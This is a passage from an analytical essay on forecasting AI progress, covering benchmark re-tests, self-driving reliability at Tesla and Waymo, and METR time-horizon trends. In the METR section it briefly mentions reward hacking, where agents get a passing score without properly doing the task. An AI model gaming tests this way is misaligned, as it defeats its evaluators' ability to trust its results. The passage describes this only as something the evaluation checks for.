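- Changing the *temperature*, which controls how random the model's choices are, moved scores by up to 15 points.
- Running the same model on different groups of computers moved scores by up to 8 points, even after averaging over several seeds.
- Using different testing software usually made a difference of 1 or 2 points, though one model scored 22.2% with one program and 17.7% with another.
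- Cutting off long answers lowered scores, as did leaving out the prompt format that a model had learned to expect.

For the re-test, Hochlehnert and colleagues chose good settings for each model, used the same software throughout and averaged ten runs on the smallest tests. They also added the 2025 AIME, which was harder and newer. The table shows the starting model, which has 1.5 billion parameters, and four versions that other teams had improved with reinforcement learning:

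| Model | 2024 AIME | 2025 AIME |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 28.7% | 22.3% |
| Open-RS1 | 28.9% | 21.3% |
| STILL-3 | 34.7% | 24.0% |
| FastCuRL | 36.3% | 27.0% |
| DeepScaleR | 37.0% | 30.3% |

Open-RS's reported gains of 10 to 15% on several tests almost disappeared when Hochlehnert and colleagues retested it. FastCuRL gained 7.6 points on the 2024 problems but only 4.7 on the 2025 ones, which they take as a sign of overfitting to the older test. Only DeepScaleR improved robustly, by about 8 points on both.

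They also found no significant improvement in STILL-3. That may be slightly harsh, because its 6-point gain on the 2024 problems is larger than the noise that usually remains after ten runs. But it gained less than 2 points on the 2025 problems, and a few 6-point gaps will appear by chance when researchers compare many models on many tests.

The choice of baseline mattered here too. Reinforcement learning raised a 7-billion-parameter model's score on a 500-problem test from 64.3% to 79.4%, a large and real gain. But the model's original developers had already released a version trained to follow instructions that scored 82.9%. A paper that compared the new version only with the model before reinforcement learning could report 15 points of progress without matching the best existing version.

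Training on worked solutions from larger models held up much better. One model trained this way, OpenThinker, scored 30.5% on the 2024 AIME, up from 12.3% for the model it started from, and 26.0% on the 2025 AIME, up from 7.3%. These gains are real, but they show a small model catching up with larger ones, so they are weak evidence of how fast the best models are improving.

Its successor, OpenThinker2, scored even higher on both AIME tests, with 53.0% and 41.0%. But its score fell from 88.3% to 81.6% on the 500-problem test and from 55.6% to 46.9% on a set of olympiad problems. Its developers had not reported results on the tests where it got worse. They could honestly have believed that they were improving its mathematics in general.

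These results concern small public models from early 2025. They don't show that the leading companies' progress was an illusion or that reinforcement learning fails. Open Reasoner Zero, which was trained with reinforcement learning, beat the instruction-following version of its base model on five of the six tests. Luck also affects scores less on larger tests, so it could hardly have produced the large gains that Khatri and colleagues measured.

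A precise score can still mislead if the test does not measure the ability it is named for. *LLMs are not stochastic parrots* (2026) reports that Llama-3-70B, an older model, struggled with tasks in invented languages despite scoring 93.0% on a test of school science reasoning. The paper favors the explanation that at least some standard tests do not require the reasoning they are supposed to measure. The tasks in invented languages may instead require a different skill, but the paper argues that many things people call reasoning require extracting a rule from meaning.

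*Line Goes Up?* (2025) goes further, arguing that rapid gains on tests exaggerate the progress of language models in general. Developers can fit models too closely to the tests, and few tests have predicted performance on real work well. The re-test of small models supports the concern about fitting. But the paper's conclusion that reasoning models offered no general solution now looks weaker. Models have since proved new theorems, which developers can't achieve by fitting them to known answers.

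### Good reasons to stay with a method

A team can be right to keep a method even when a better one exists. If the invoice office expected to replace both programs in a month, it should keep the old one, because the new one would not make up for the lost work in that time. The office also can't know the results in the later weeks of the table in advance. If only one new program in ten is better and each needs a four-week trial, the office could spend 36 weeks testing the other nine first. March warns that organisations that only explore end up with too many undeveloped ideas and too little skill at any of them.

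Hindsight makes these decisions look easier than they were. Levitt and March note that after an event has happened, people overestimate how likely it was. Before BERT, some researchers had concluded that document retrieval had little room left to improve, because a standard ranking formula did about as well as people. The flat scores fitted that explanation as well as the one that seems obvious after BERT, that the field needed a new approach. Researchers could have noticed the plateau at the time by collecting published results, as Armstrong and colleagues did, but they could not have learned from those results whether a much better approach existed.

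Stories about stalled projects may also be easier to remember than stories about steady improvement. Dreyfus mentions that programs of his time already played draughts extremely well, but his book is famous for the fields where researchers were disappointed. A list of famous failures is therefore poor evidence of how often teams get stuck. The survey of document retrieval is better evidence because it covered every relevant paper at the conferences it examined, including forgotten ones. But it included only published work, and a team that tries a new approach and gets a lower score often has nothing to publish.

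## Self-driving cars and the cost of reliability

A team can take many years to reach its goal without ever getting stuck, because a finished product may have to fail thousands of times less often than a good demonstration. In October 2025 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's self-driving work from 2017 to 2022, why self-driving cars had taken a decade (*Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*). Around 2014, Karpathy had ridden in a car from the Google project that later became Waymo. It drove him around Palo Alto perfectly, and he thought the technology was very close. He then spent five years at Tesla gaining "maybe three nines or two nines" of reliability.

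A *nine of reliability* is a tenfold cut in the failure rate, so 90% success is one nine, 99% is two and 99.9% is three. Karpathy thinks every nine takes the same amount of work. If so, building a demonstration that works nine times in ten is only the first of many equal stages.

One perfect ride is weak evidence that a self-driving car has reached even 90% reliability, the "first nine". If a car makes a mistake on half its rides, half of its visitors still get a perfect ride. Karpathy mentions that a truck from Carnegie Mellon University was already driving itself on roads in 1986.

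The number of nines a car needs depends on what counts as a failure. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the research organisation RAND, gives human drivers in the United States about 190 reported crashes and 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. For ten-mile trips, that is one crash in about 53,000 trips (4.7 nines) and one death in about 9 million (7 nines). A team that starts with one nine and adds two or three every five years, the pace Karpathy remembers, would match the human crash rate after six to nine years and the human death rate after 10 to 15. Steady progress at that pace is therefore slow enough to explain a long delay without any plateau.

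### What a nine costs

If every nine takes the same effort w, the failure rate falls exponentially with total effort x:

failure rate = (starting rate) × 10^(−x/w)

Under a power law with exponent α, each nine instead multiplies the total effort by 10^(1/α). The difference is enormous after only a few nines:

| How failures fall | Effort for one more nine | Effort for three more nines |
|---|---|---|
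| Same work for every nine | w more | 3w more |
| Power law, α = 1 | 10 times the total so far | 1,000 times |
| Power law, α = 0.5 | 100 times | 1 million times |
| Power law, α = 0.322 | About 1,300 times | About 2 billion times |

Karpathy's experience doesn't show which of these describes driving, because he was presumably judging the work by the years it took, and Tesla had more cars, data and computing power each year. With α = 1, a team whose effort grows 2.5-fold every year gains two nines in five years. Each nine takes the same time, but only because the team's effort keeps growing.

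A team's progress moves towards the power law as failures become rarer and harder to find. At one failure in 10,000 trips, the team has to drive about 10,000 trips to see one. Suppose each failure it sees leads to a repair that removes a tenth of the remaining failures. Every 22 repairs then add another nine. Starting from one failure in ten trips, the team needs about 820 trips to see 22 failures. The next nine takes about 8,200 trips, and the one after that 82,000. Each nine takes the engineers the same amount of repair work, as Karpathy says, but the driving follows a power law with α = 1.

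### The long tail

That example is optimistic, since it assumes that each repair removes a fixed share of whatever failures remain. Philip Koopman, a researcher at Carnegie Mellon who works on the safety of self-driving cars, explained why a repair may achieve far less. In *Software Risk and Autonomy* (Koopman, 2018), he imagined a car that meets a dangerous surprise once every million miles. Its developer drives a billion test miles and fixes every problem it sees. The result depends on how many kinds of surprise there are:

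- If there are 100 kinds, each turns up once every 100 million miles. The developer sees each kind about ten times and, with luck, fixes them all.
- If there are 100,000 kinds, each turns up once every 100 billion miles. The developer sees only about 1% of them. After a billion miles of testing and about a thousand repairs, the car meets a surprise every 1.01 million miles.

The car's failure rate before testing is the same in both cases, so the developer could not have used it to tell which case applied.

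Koopman calls this the *heavy tail ceiling*. A heavy or long tail is a large number of events that are each very rare but together happen fairly often. His summary, *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018), warns that such a tail could make it impossible to reach acceptable safety just by driving, finding failures and fixing them. More miles would still help, so the problem is very slow progress and not strictly a ceiling. If there were 100,000 kinds of surprise, the developer would need about 230 billion miles to gain one nine of reliability, roughly as far as everyone in the United States drives in a month.

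Some real surprises are much rarer than others. Suppose the second most common kind happens a quarter as often as the most common, the third a ninth as often and the tenth a hundredth as often. To cut the total rate of surprises tenfold, the developer has to fix ten times as many kinds, and the rarest of those are 100 times less common. Each extra nine of reliability then takes 100 times as many miles as the last, which is the harsh case of α = 0.5. Nobody knows the true exponent for driving. In *Unveiling Uniform Shifted Power Law in Stochastic Human and Autonomous Driving Behavior*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025) found that a form of power law fits rare behaviour in both human-driven and automated vehicles. This makes a heavy tail more plausible, but they studied how vehicles behave and did not count kinds of surprise.

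Developers can also test cars in simulation or on closed courses, which is faster or safer than waiting for problems to arise on public roads. But Koopman points out that these methods cover only the situations someone has thought of. A car that understood new situations well enough to handle them the first time would leave developers with far fewer rare cases to address than these methods do, because what it learned from one situation would apply to many others.

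Much of the tail consists of ordinary things in unusual combinations. In *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, Koopman gives the example of a person with one hand on the pole of a stop sign. If the pole is fixed in the ground, the car should wait for the person to cross and then go. If the person is a construction worker holding up the sign, the car must stay stopped until the worker turns it around. The training data surely include people, poles and stop signs, but they may not include enough examples of the two situations for the car to learn the difference.

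Even a car that has become safe enough needs a very long record to prove it. Kalra and Paddock calculated how long. If R is the chance that a car completes a mile without a failure, its chance of completing n miles without one is R^n. To be 95% confident that the car is at least that reliable, a tester needs R^n to be no more than 5%, which gives

n = ln(0.05) / ln(R)

To show statistically that self-driving cars have a death rate no higher than that of human drivers, a tester would need 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance. Measuring a death rate of that size to within 20% would mean observing about 96 deaths over 8.8 billion miles, which would take the same fleet about 400 years. Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so a few million miles without an injury can be enough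 to show the same for injuries.

### Tesla's forecasts and results

Musk has been giving dates for self-driving for more than ten years. The table shows some of the clearest:

| Year of forecast | What Musk expected | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | A Tesla drives from Los Angeles to New York within the year with no intervention | No such trip |
| 2019 | More than a million Tesla robotaxis in 2020 | Tesla had no driverless taxis in 2020 |
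| 2022 | Tesla solves self-driving that year | Drivers still had to supervise at the end of the year |
| 2026 | Driverless Teslas work everywhere on Earth in 2027 | Not yet known |

Musk made the last of these forecasts at Tesla's shareholder meeting on 3 December 2026, where he said he was 99% confident (Ehsan, 2026, *Elon Musk Is "99% Confident" Tesla's Unsupervised Self-Driving Will Work Everywhere*). He did not give probabilities for the earlier forecasts in the table, but someone who is right 99% of the time would miss three in a row in only one of a million sets of three forecasts.

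Tesla's own plan was much narrower six weeks earlier. *Tesla pushes unsupervised FSD to Q2 2027, and only inside Robotaxi zones* (Lambert, 2026) reports that the company's AI chief, Ashok Elluswamy, expected customers' cars to drive unsupervised in the second quarter of 2027. (FSD, or Full Self-Driving, is Tesla's driving software.) At first, owners would have to add their cars to Tesla's taxi network, which operates in parts of six metropolitan areas. The taxis mostly use slower roads, and in the San Francisco Bay Area they still have a safety driver.

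Tesla's Robotaxi service is real but small, with about two dozen cars in August (Lambert, 2026, *Tesla confirms Cybercab launch coming next week*). By then, the Austin fleet seemed to be operating without supervisors (Bonk, 2026, *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised*). By early September, Tesla had announced 1 million unsupervised miles (Dow, 2026, *Tesla announces Robotaxi has driven 1 million unsupervised miles*), and by 21 October the total was nearly 2 million.

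Two million miles is too short a distance to show that Tesla's taxis are safe. Human drivers in the United States cause an average of about 1.5 reported injuries over that distance, and they would cause none in about a fifth of such stretches. Even a record with no injuries would therefore be weak evidence that the taxis are safer than human drivers.

Tesla has fundamentally changed its software twice, and each change solved a real problem, but neither made its cars reliably self-driving. The company first switched from single images to video. In 2024 it replaced most of its hand-written driving rules with a neural network trained end to end on examples of human driving, so programmers no longer had to foresee every situation and write a rule for it. Koopman thinks this method produces sophisticated behaviour with less engineering at first. But if the network learns a bad behaviour, it can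 be hard to work out which training data will remove it.

The car's computer was also a problem. Tesla introduced its Hardware 3 computer in 2019, and about 4 million of its cars have one. In April 2026 Musk admitted that these cars cannot drive unsupervised. In December he described what looked like a hardware defect, according to IT之家's *影响全球约400万辆特斯拉汽车，马斯克承认HW3硬件有缺陷* (2026). Hardware 3 has only about an eighth of the effective memory bandwidth of its successor, AI4, although Tesla had designed it to have about a third.

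Memory bandwidth is the speed at which a chip can read stored data, and it limits how large a network the car can run in time to react. AI4 reads 224 gigabytes a second, and Hardware 3 reads an eighth of that, or 28. If a car has to read its whole network ten times a second, Hardware 3 could use a network of at most 2.8 gigabytes and AI4 one of 22.4. Before December, Tesla had blamed the shortfall on underestimating how much computing power self-driving would need.

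Older Teslas face a ceiling in the strict sense, since Musk no longer expects any software to make them drive unsupervised. Tesla could keep improving the software on newer cars while owners of older ones waited for unsupervised driving that would never come. Lambert (2026), in *Tesla skipped the most important shareholder question on its earnings call*, reports that in October the company did not answer a popular shareholder question about upgrades. WinFuture's *Tesla* (2026) says that Musk has since raised the possibility of a discount on a new car for people who bought the driving software.

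Outsiders have mostly judged how fast Tesla's supervised software is improving from the records of volunteers, who log their drives and note each time they take over. These records are imperfect because the volunteers choose to take part, choose their own routes, and may disagree about which interventions prevented a crash. Someone who takes over early never learns whether the car would have handled the situation. As drivers come to trust the software, they may also intervene less even if it hasn't improved.

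The records are also too short to measure rare failures. If volunteers log 20,000 miles with a new version and record two serious failures, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from one in 3,000 miles to one in 80,000. That range spans more than a factor of ten, or one nine of reliability, and volunteers have to start counting again with the next version.

### Waymo's results

Waymo has a far larger record. Dmitri Dolgov, one of its leaders, told the investment firm a16z that about a dozen people started the project at Google in 2009. By September 2026, the public could take Waymo's driverless taxis in 14 cities (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). *Waymo Plans to Increase Its Robotaxi Fleet Fivefold* (Herger, 2026) lists 15 metropolitan areas in October and a fleet of about 4,000 to 4,500 vehicles. Waymo reportedly wants 20,000 by the end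 of 2027 (Stumpf, *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*).

Waymo's cars add 50 million miles every quarter, according to El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026). At that rate, they drive as many miles in about four days as Tesla's cars have driven unsupervised in total.

Several studies have compared Waymo's crashes with those of human drivers. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) summarises a study by Kusano and colleagues, who found 80% fewer crashes with reported injuries and 55% fewer crashes reported to the police over 7.1 million miles. A later comparison over 56.7 million miles found that the largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections. Both studies appeared in a peer-reviewed journal.

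Waymo has also had fewer insurance claims than human drivers. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) describes a study of 25.3 million miles in which Waymo had 88% fewer claims for property damage and 92% fewer for injuries. Compared with people driving new cars with modern safety features, Waymo had 86% and 90% fewer.

Waymo's own researchers worked on these comparisons, so they warrant some caution. But the results agree across different kinds of data, and El Español reports that the advantage has not shrunk as the service has grown. A 92% reduction in injury claims makes Waymo about one nine better than people at avoiding them.

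There is much less evidence on deaths. Waymo passed 200 million miles in February 2026 and, at its current pace, should have passed 275 million since then. But Kalra and Paddock's figure of 275 million miles assumes no deaths over that distance. Driving 8.8 billion miles would take about 44 years at the present rate, or about nine years with five times as many cars.

In figures published by California's regulator, the failure rate of self-driving cars depends heavily on how failure is defined. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, reports that Waymo gave about 357,000 rides a week in September, 50% more than a year earlier. From July to September, Waymo reported 6.0 collisions per million miles, counting even the most minor contact, the lowest rate in the seven quarters with comparable figures. The cars also needed help from remote staff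 4.9 times per 1,000 miles, the same rate as in the previous quarter.

The average ride with a passenger was 4.25 miles long. If only collisions count as failures, Waymo achieved about 4.6 nines of reliability per ride. If every request for help also counts, it achieved about 1.7, because roughly one ride in 48 needed help. The cars rely on people to cover this gap of almost three nines, although not every request for help would have ended in a crash.

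Karpathy suspected something like this when he said that companies had moved the person "to somewhere where you can't see them". Koopman goes further and calls current services a hybrid of computer and human drivers. He thinks they can be safe, but only if the car asks for help when it needs it, and the human assistant understands the scene, has enough time and control to fix the problem, and doesn't make a mistake. The car's part is hard because machine-learning systems tend to be overconfident in situations they haven't trained on.

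### What held self-driving back

Waymo has said that gradually turning driver assistance into full self-driving is a "false summit". Lambert (2026), in *Waymo takes a shot at Tesla's self-driving*, interprets the remark as aimed at Tesla. This view attributes Tesla's delay to a local maximum. A system that needs a person to take over every thousand miles can be excellent driver assistance but is useless as a driverless taxi, so a company that sells driver assistance may keep improving a design that is wrong for full self-driving.

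Waymo competes with Tesla, and Karpathy, who used to run Tesla's programme, takes the opposite view. He said that Waymo got an early start by packing many sensors into each car, while Tesla chose the more scalable approach. His argument is a serious one because a larger fleet encounters rare situations sooner. If 4 million cars each drive 12,000 miles a year, they cover Koopman's 230 billion miles in less than five years, while Waymo at its present size would need more than a thousand years. But an unexpected situation helps Tesla only if the car or its driver notices that something went wrong and Tesla gets the recording.

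A local maximum can't be the whole explanation, because Waymo started from a different design and also took more than a decade. Both companies had to deal with the tail, and Waymo still does. Koopman cites a case from *Wired* in which a school district tried to help train Waymo's cars to stop for school buses, and it didn't work. This failure is hard to reconcile with the simple picture in which a developer fixes every problem it sees, because a repair may not last, or may not work at all, even when the problem involves something as common as a school bus.

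Regulation seems a weaker explanation for the early delays. Philip Koopman told the US Congress in 2023 that existing rules did not meaningfully limit companies' ability to develop self-driving technology (*Testimony of Dr. Philip Koopman*). He said the technology would easily take five more years to mature, and perhaps 25. Rules matter more once a company has a working car. Ehsan notes that each country sets its own rules for driverless operation, so Musk's forecast for 2027 could fail even if the software worked everywhere.

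Cost also matters more when expanding a technology than when inventing it. Karpathy said in 2025 that Waymo had very few cars because they were not economical. Waymo has many more now, but 47.9% of its miles in California last quarter carried no passenger, up from 41.1% the quarter before. Hubbard suggests that the fleet may have grown faster than demand, or that Waymo may have been using cars to prepare for new areas. Those miles bring in no fares and still need remote staff.

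The long tail therefore looks like the main cause of delay that Tesla and Waymo share. Changes of approach and an underpowered computer probably explain part of why Tesla is still years behind Waymo, while regulation and cost affect how quickly a working service spreads. This division of causes is a judgement, since nobody can rerun the history with better chips or a shorter tail. Koopman doubts that developers will solve the tail in the foreseeable future without human help, but Waymo's safety record shows that a company can offer a useful service before solving it.

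### Whether software agents face the same march

Karpathy's years at Tesla are one reason he expects useful AI agents to take about a decade. An *agent* here is an AI system that carries out a task on its own, such as writing and testing a program. Patel raised several objections to the comparison, and the most familiar concerns the cost of failure. A human driver makes a mistake about every 400,000 miles or seven years, he said, and a coding agent would also be hard to release if it had to go seven years without one. (The two figures don't fit an ordinary driver, who would need decades to drive that far, but the distance is close to Kalra and Paddock's crash rates.)

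Karpathy had already argued that important software shares this problem, because one security flaw can expose the personal data of hundreds of millions of people, though he granted that much casual programming does not share it. Patel added in support that an agent writes code constantly, so it would do seven years of human work in much less than seven years. If it made as many errors per line as a person, serious mistakes would happen more often.

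Both are right, but about different jobs. A programmer can test code, ask a colleague to review it and reverse a change, while a car can't undo a left turn. If checking catches nine errors in ten, uncaught errors fall tenfold, which adds a nine of reliability even if the agent doesn't improve. Waymo's remote staff play a similar role to the checker, but they help only when a car requests it, while a reviewer may have to read everything the agent produces. An agent that makes mistakes without flagging any uncertainty could therefore save much less labour than its success rate suggests.

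Patel's second objection concerns the long tail. Self-driving teams spent much of the decade building basic perception and some common sense so that a car could, for example, respond sensibly to a person waving it down the road. Language models now provide much of that understanding from the start. Deploying them in a new field might therefore be like taking a working self-driving car to a new city, which is hard but doesn't take ten years.

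Karpathy wasn't sure how much of this understanding comes without extra work. He agreed that language models bring more general intelligence in a single system, and suggested that a special-purpose driver may be harder to build in some ways because it doesn't emerge from a larger general effort. But he thought the models still had many gaps and did not generalise automatically.

Waymo's expansion gives Patel's comparison some support. The company's safety figures through December 2025 covered four metropolitan areas, and it was operating in 15 by the following October, so new cities do seem to come much faster than the first ones. It is less clear that a language model starting a new kind of work is like Waymo entering its fifth city rather than its first. That depends on whether the model's mistakes in the new field come mostly from things it already understands in other settings.

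One of Patel's objections was that a car has to react immediately using its onboard chip, which limits the size of its network, while an office worker can usually wait for a larger model to answer. Tesla's trouble with Hardware 3 shows how severe this limit can be. Karpathy roughly agreed with Patel, but expected that serving huge numbers of office workers would have its own speed requirements. Another objection was that a company can run another copy of a model for far less than the price of another car. Karpathy agreed completely, saying that "bits are a million times easier" than anything physical.

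He still expected society to slow agents down in ways that are hard to foresee. People have disabled Waymo's cars by placing traffic cones on them, and he wondered what the equivalent would be for agents. Insurers and courts will also have to decide who pays for an agent's mistakes.

Time horizons allow a rough comparison between the progress of self-driving cars and AI agents toward reliability. If an agent were equally likely to fail in every minute of a task, Claude Opus 4.6, with its 50% time horizon of 719 minutes, would reach 90% success on tasks of about 109 minutes, 99% on tasks of 10 minutes and 99.9% on tasks of one minute. Real failures are less evenly spread, since some tasks contain one difficult step and others none.

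On the same assumption, an extra nine of reliability on a task of fixed length requires a time horizon about ten times as long, or 3.3 doublings. If time horizons doubled every six months, each nine would take about 20 months, which is close to the pace Karpathy remembers from Tesla. Agents would then gain nines at a steady rate, as Tesla did, for as long as the exponential growth continued. A driverless car needs at least five nines, but a programmer who can check an agent's result in a minute may need only one or two.

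## Whether a plateau can be seen in advance

Time horizons have grown exponentially so far, but they could still plateau, because the early part of a logistic curve looks almost like an exponential and gives very little information about the ceiling. The table shows two logistic curves with the same growth rate, r = 1. Curve A has a ceiling of K = 100 and an inflection point at t₀ = 5, while curve B has a ceiling of K = 1,000 and an inflection point at t₀ = 7.3.

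| Time t | Curve A (ceiling 100) | Curve B (ceiling 1,000) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.67 | 0.68 |
| 1 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| 2 | 4.7 | 5.0 |
| 4 | 27 | 36 |
| 6 | 73 | 214 |
| 10 | 99 | 937 |

At t = 2 the curves differ by about 5%, so a forecaster whose measurements were less precise than that couldn't tell which curve her data followed. By t = 10, curve B is more than nine times as high as curve A.

The formula shows why. Long before the inflection point, a logistic curve is approximately

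y ≈ K e^(−rt₀) × e^(rt)

Forecasters can therefore estimate the growth rate r and the product K e^(−rt₀) from early data, but not the ceiling K by itself. With r = 1, a ceiling ten times as high gives nearly the same early scores if the inflection point t₀ comes ln 10, or about 2.3, units of time later.

A logistic curve bends away from its initial exponential from the start, but the bend is tiny at first. The percentage by which the curve is below that exponential equals the percentage of its ceiling it has reached, so it is 5% below at 5% of its ceiling and 50% below at the inflection point. Its growth rate falls by the same percentage, so the doubling time at the inflection point is twice its initial value. A forecaster can look for a lengthening doubling time, but she has to estimate the original growth rate from the same data, and a slight bend can look like a slightly slower exponential.

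### How METR measures time horizons

METR introduced its measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), when leading models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a time horizon of about 50 minutes. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure:

1. Skilled people attempt each task against the clock. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times as the task's length, so times of one hour and four hours give two hours.
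2. An AI agent attempts each task six times with the same instructions, and a program scores the results. METR's staff check suspicious runs for *reward hacking*, which means getting a passing score without doing the task properly.
3. METR fits a logistic curve to the agent's chance of success on tasks of different lengths and reads off the 50% time horizon.
4. METR plots the time horizons of successive models against their release dates and fits an exponential trend.

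The people doing the tasks have about five years of experience on average but know nothing about the project. METR therefore compares a two-hour task to two hours of work by a new hire, who may be much slower than someone familiar with the code. Even when a model's average success rate is 50%, its results vary widely between tasks of similar length. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

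Measured human times are scarcest for the long tasks, which matter most for the newest models. Nguyen and Fithian note that METR used an expert's estimate instead of a measured time for 29% of its tasks. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) enlarged the collection from 170 tasks to 228, but only 5 of the 31 tasks lasting eight hours or more had measured human times.

Changing the tasks also changed the trend:

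| Models included | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

In the first row, both columns use the old scores for models from before 2023. On the new tasks, two versions of GPT-4 scored 35% and 57% lower than before and GPT-5 scored 55% higher, which made the growth between them steeper. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different range of difficulty. Either way, the doubling time has shortened since 2019, whereas on a single logistic curve it could only get longer.

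Individual scores are too imprecise to show the start of a slowdown. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives an estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. With errors of a factor of two or more, a single score can't distinguish an exponential from a logistic curve that has already reached its inflection point. A trend across many models is more informative, but only if their errors aren't all in the same direction.

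### A sigmoid fitted in February 2026

Ge, Bastani and Bastani argued in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) that METR's data supported a coming plateau about as well as continued exponential growth. They used the scores of 15 models that were state of the art when released, from GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. METR had reported that a logistic curve put the inflection point far in the future, but Ge and colleagues' own logistic fit put it at 6 June 2025, eight months before their paper came out.

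A logistic curve reaches half its ceiling at its inflection point. METR's scores on either side of the fitted curve's inflection point were 94 minutes for OpenAI's o3 in April and 109 minutes for xAI's Grok 4 in July. The fitted curve therefore implies that time horizons would never get much above 200 minutes.

This result depends heavily on how the fit measures errors. Ge and colleagues minimised the squared errors in the time horizons themselves, while METR minimises the squared errors in their logarithms. Suppose an early model has a time horizon of 4 minutes and a late one has a time horizon of 200, and a curve predicts 8 and 180. The errors are 4 and 20 minutes, so after squaring, the late model counts 25 times as much. On a logarithmic scale, the early prediction is off by one doubling and the late one by 0.15 of a doubling, so after squaring, the early model counts about 43 times as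 much.

A fit in minutes or hours therefore mostly follows the last few points, which happened to rise in roughly a straight line in 2025, while a fit in log-hours follows the rate of growth over the whole period. Ge and colleagues' curve missed the scores by about 5 minutes on average, compared with 18 for METR's exponential, but they acknowledge that this comparison is unfair because METR's curve wasn't fitted to minimise that kind of error.

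Fitting the logarithm of the score seems better than fitting minutes, because the uncertainty grows with the score. METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.5 on the old tasks ran from 110 to 1,268 minutes, while its interval for an early version of GPT-4 ran from 2.5 to 10.3 minutes. Fitting in minutes gives the most weight to the scores METR knows least precisely. METR also warns that when a logistic curve is fitted only to data from its left side, small changes in the data can give very different ceilings.

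Ge and colleagues' second model is more interesting, because it tries to explain the growth:

time horizon = γ₁ × base × (1 + γ₂ × reasoning)

Here "base" is what a model can do without special training in reasoning, and "reasoning" is what that training adds. Each follows its own logistic curve, and γ₁ and γ₂ set how much each contributes. In the fit, base ability reaches its inflection point on 21 November 2024 and reasoning reaches its own on 6 June 2026.

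Because the two factors are multiplied, one can keep the product growing quickly after the other has levelled off. Ge and colleagues prove a more general version for any number of evenly spaced logistic curves. The product of these curves grows exponentially at first, then at a declining rate as one curve after another levels off, and plateaus after the last. On this account, METR's exponential trend is a series of overlapping S-curves, and it will continue only if researchers keep adding new ones. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the data can't show whether another advance as large as reasoning is coming.

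### What later models scored

The single sigmoid failed quickly. It implied a ceiling of about 200 minutes, but METR had already published a score of 289 minutes for Opus 4.5 in December 2025, although that score's wide interval included the ceiling. Opus 4.6 came out in February 2026 and scored 719 minutes on the new tasks. The new tasks raised GPT-5's score by 55%. If the ceiling rose by the same proportion, it would be about 310 minutes, slightly below the bottom of Opus 4.6's interval.

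Extrapolating the long-run exponential also gave too low a forecast. Doubling METR's revised score of 293 minutes for Opus 4.5 every 196 days gives a little over six hours by the time Opus 4.6 appeared, about half of what Opus 4.6 scored. Cotra, who works at METR, had allowed for some acceleration in a January forecast, with a median of 24 hours for the end of 2026, but by early March she thought her forecasts for software engineering were much too conservative.

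Opus 4.6's score may have been partly luck. A commenter on *METR Time Horizons* pointed out that Opus 4.6's time horizon at 80% success lay close to a straight line through those of o3 and GPT-5.2. If luck did raise the score, the exponential forecast wasn't as far off as it looked, but the sigmoid's ceiling was still too low.

The model with two components is harder to judge because its forecast stayed close to METR's exponential until about July 2026 and has only just begun to diverge. After the inflection point in June, the reasoning component can at most double, and base ability should already be near its ceiling. The model therefore allows little more than one further doubling of time horizons. If the plateau isn't coming, time horizons should pass that limit within a year at recent rates.

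Ge and colleagues wanted to show that forecasts of exponential growth were fragile. They did not claim that their own forecast was rigorous, and they called continued exponential growth plausible. Their first curve ended up showing that forecasts of a plateau can be fragile too.

### Four curves that fit equally well

*(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, a statistical reanalysis, fitted four shapes to the growth of AI ability over time. As before, ability is in the exponent, so a straight line in ability means exponential growth in time horizons. The four shapes fitted the past almost equally well but gave very different forecasts of when models would have a 50% chance on much longer tasks:

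| Growth of ability | One-month tasks | 125-year tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | September 2028 | July 2032 |
| Quadratic (accelerating) | November 2027 | December 2029 |
| Power law | January 2028 | June 2030 |
| S-curve with a ceiling | Almost never | Almost never |

Some forecasters use a very long task-length threshold, such as 125 years, for an AI that can fully automate coding. The three shapes without a ceiling give dates within ten months of one another for one-month tasks, but more than two and a half years apart for 125-year tasks. Whether there is a ceiling matters far more than the choice among these three, and the data provide almost no evidence about whether one exists. The forecast therefore depends mostly on the forecaster's prior beliefs.

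A METR researcher replied that data going back to 2019 would probably favour a straight line or something slightly faster. When the reanalysis added the older models, the four shapes still fitted about equally well. The power-law shape could bend either way, but its accelerating version fitted the data better, which counted against a gradual slowdown.

The forecasts also depend on what counts as 80% success. With the straight line, models reach one-month tasks in February 2029 if the tasks are of average difficulty for their length. For randomly chosen tasks, the date moves to October 2030, because the hardest tasks lower the success rate more than the easiest ones raise it. The reanalysis treats the times humans take on tasks as exact, so its stated uncertainty is too small. A statistician who works with METR recalled hearing that, for some tasks with both an estimated and a measured time,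 only about 60% of the estimates were within a factor of three of the measured time.

In April 2026 Epoch AI tested which curves would have best predicted the performance of later models. It fitted eight curves to the results of models released up to a given date, measured how well each predicted the next six months, then moved the date forward and did it again. It used four measures of progress: its own capabilities index, the logarithm of METR's time horizons, an index of mathematics tests, and WeirdML, which tests models on unusual machine-learning problems.

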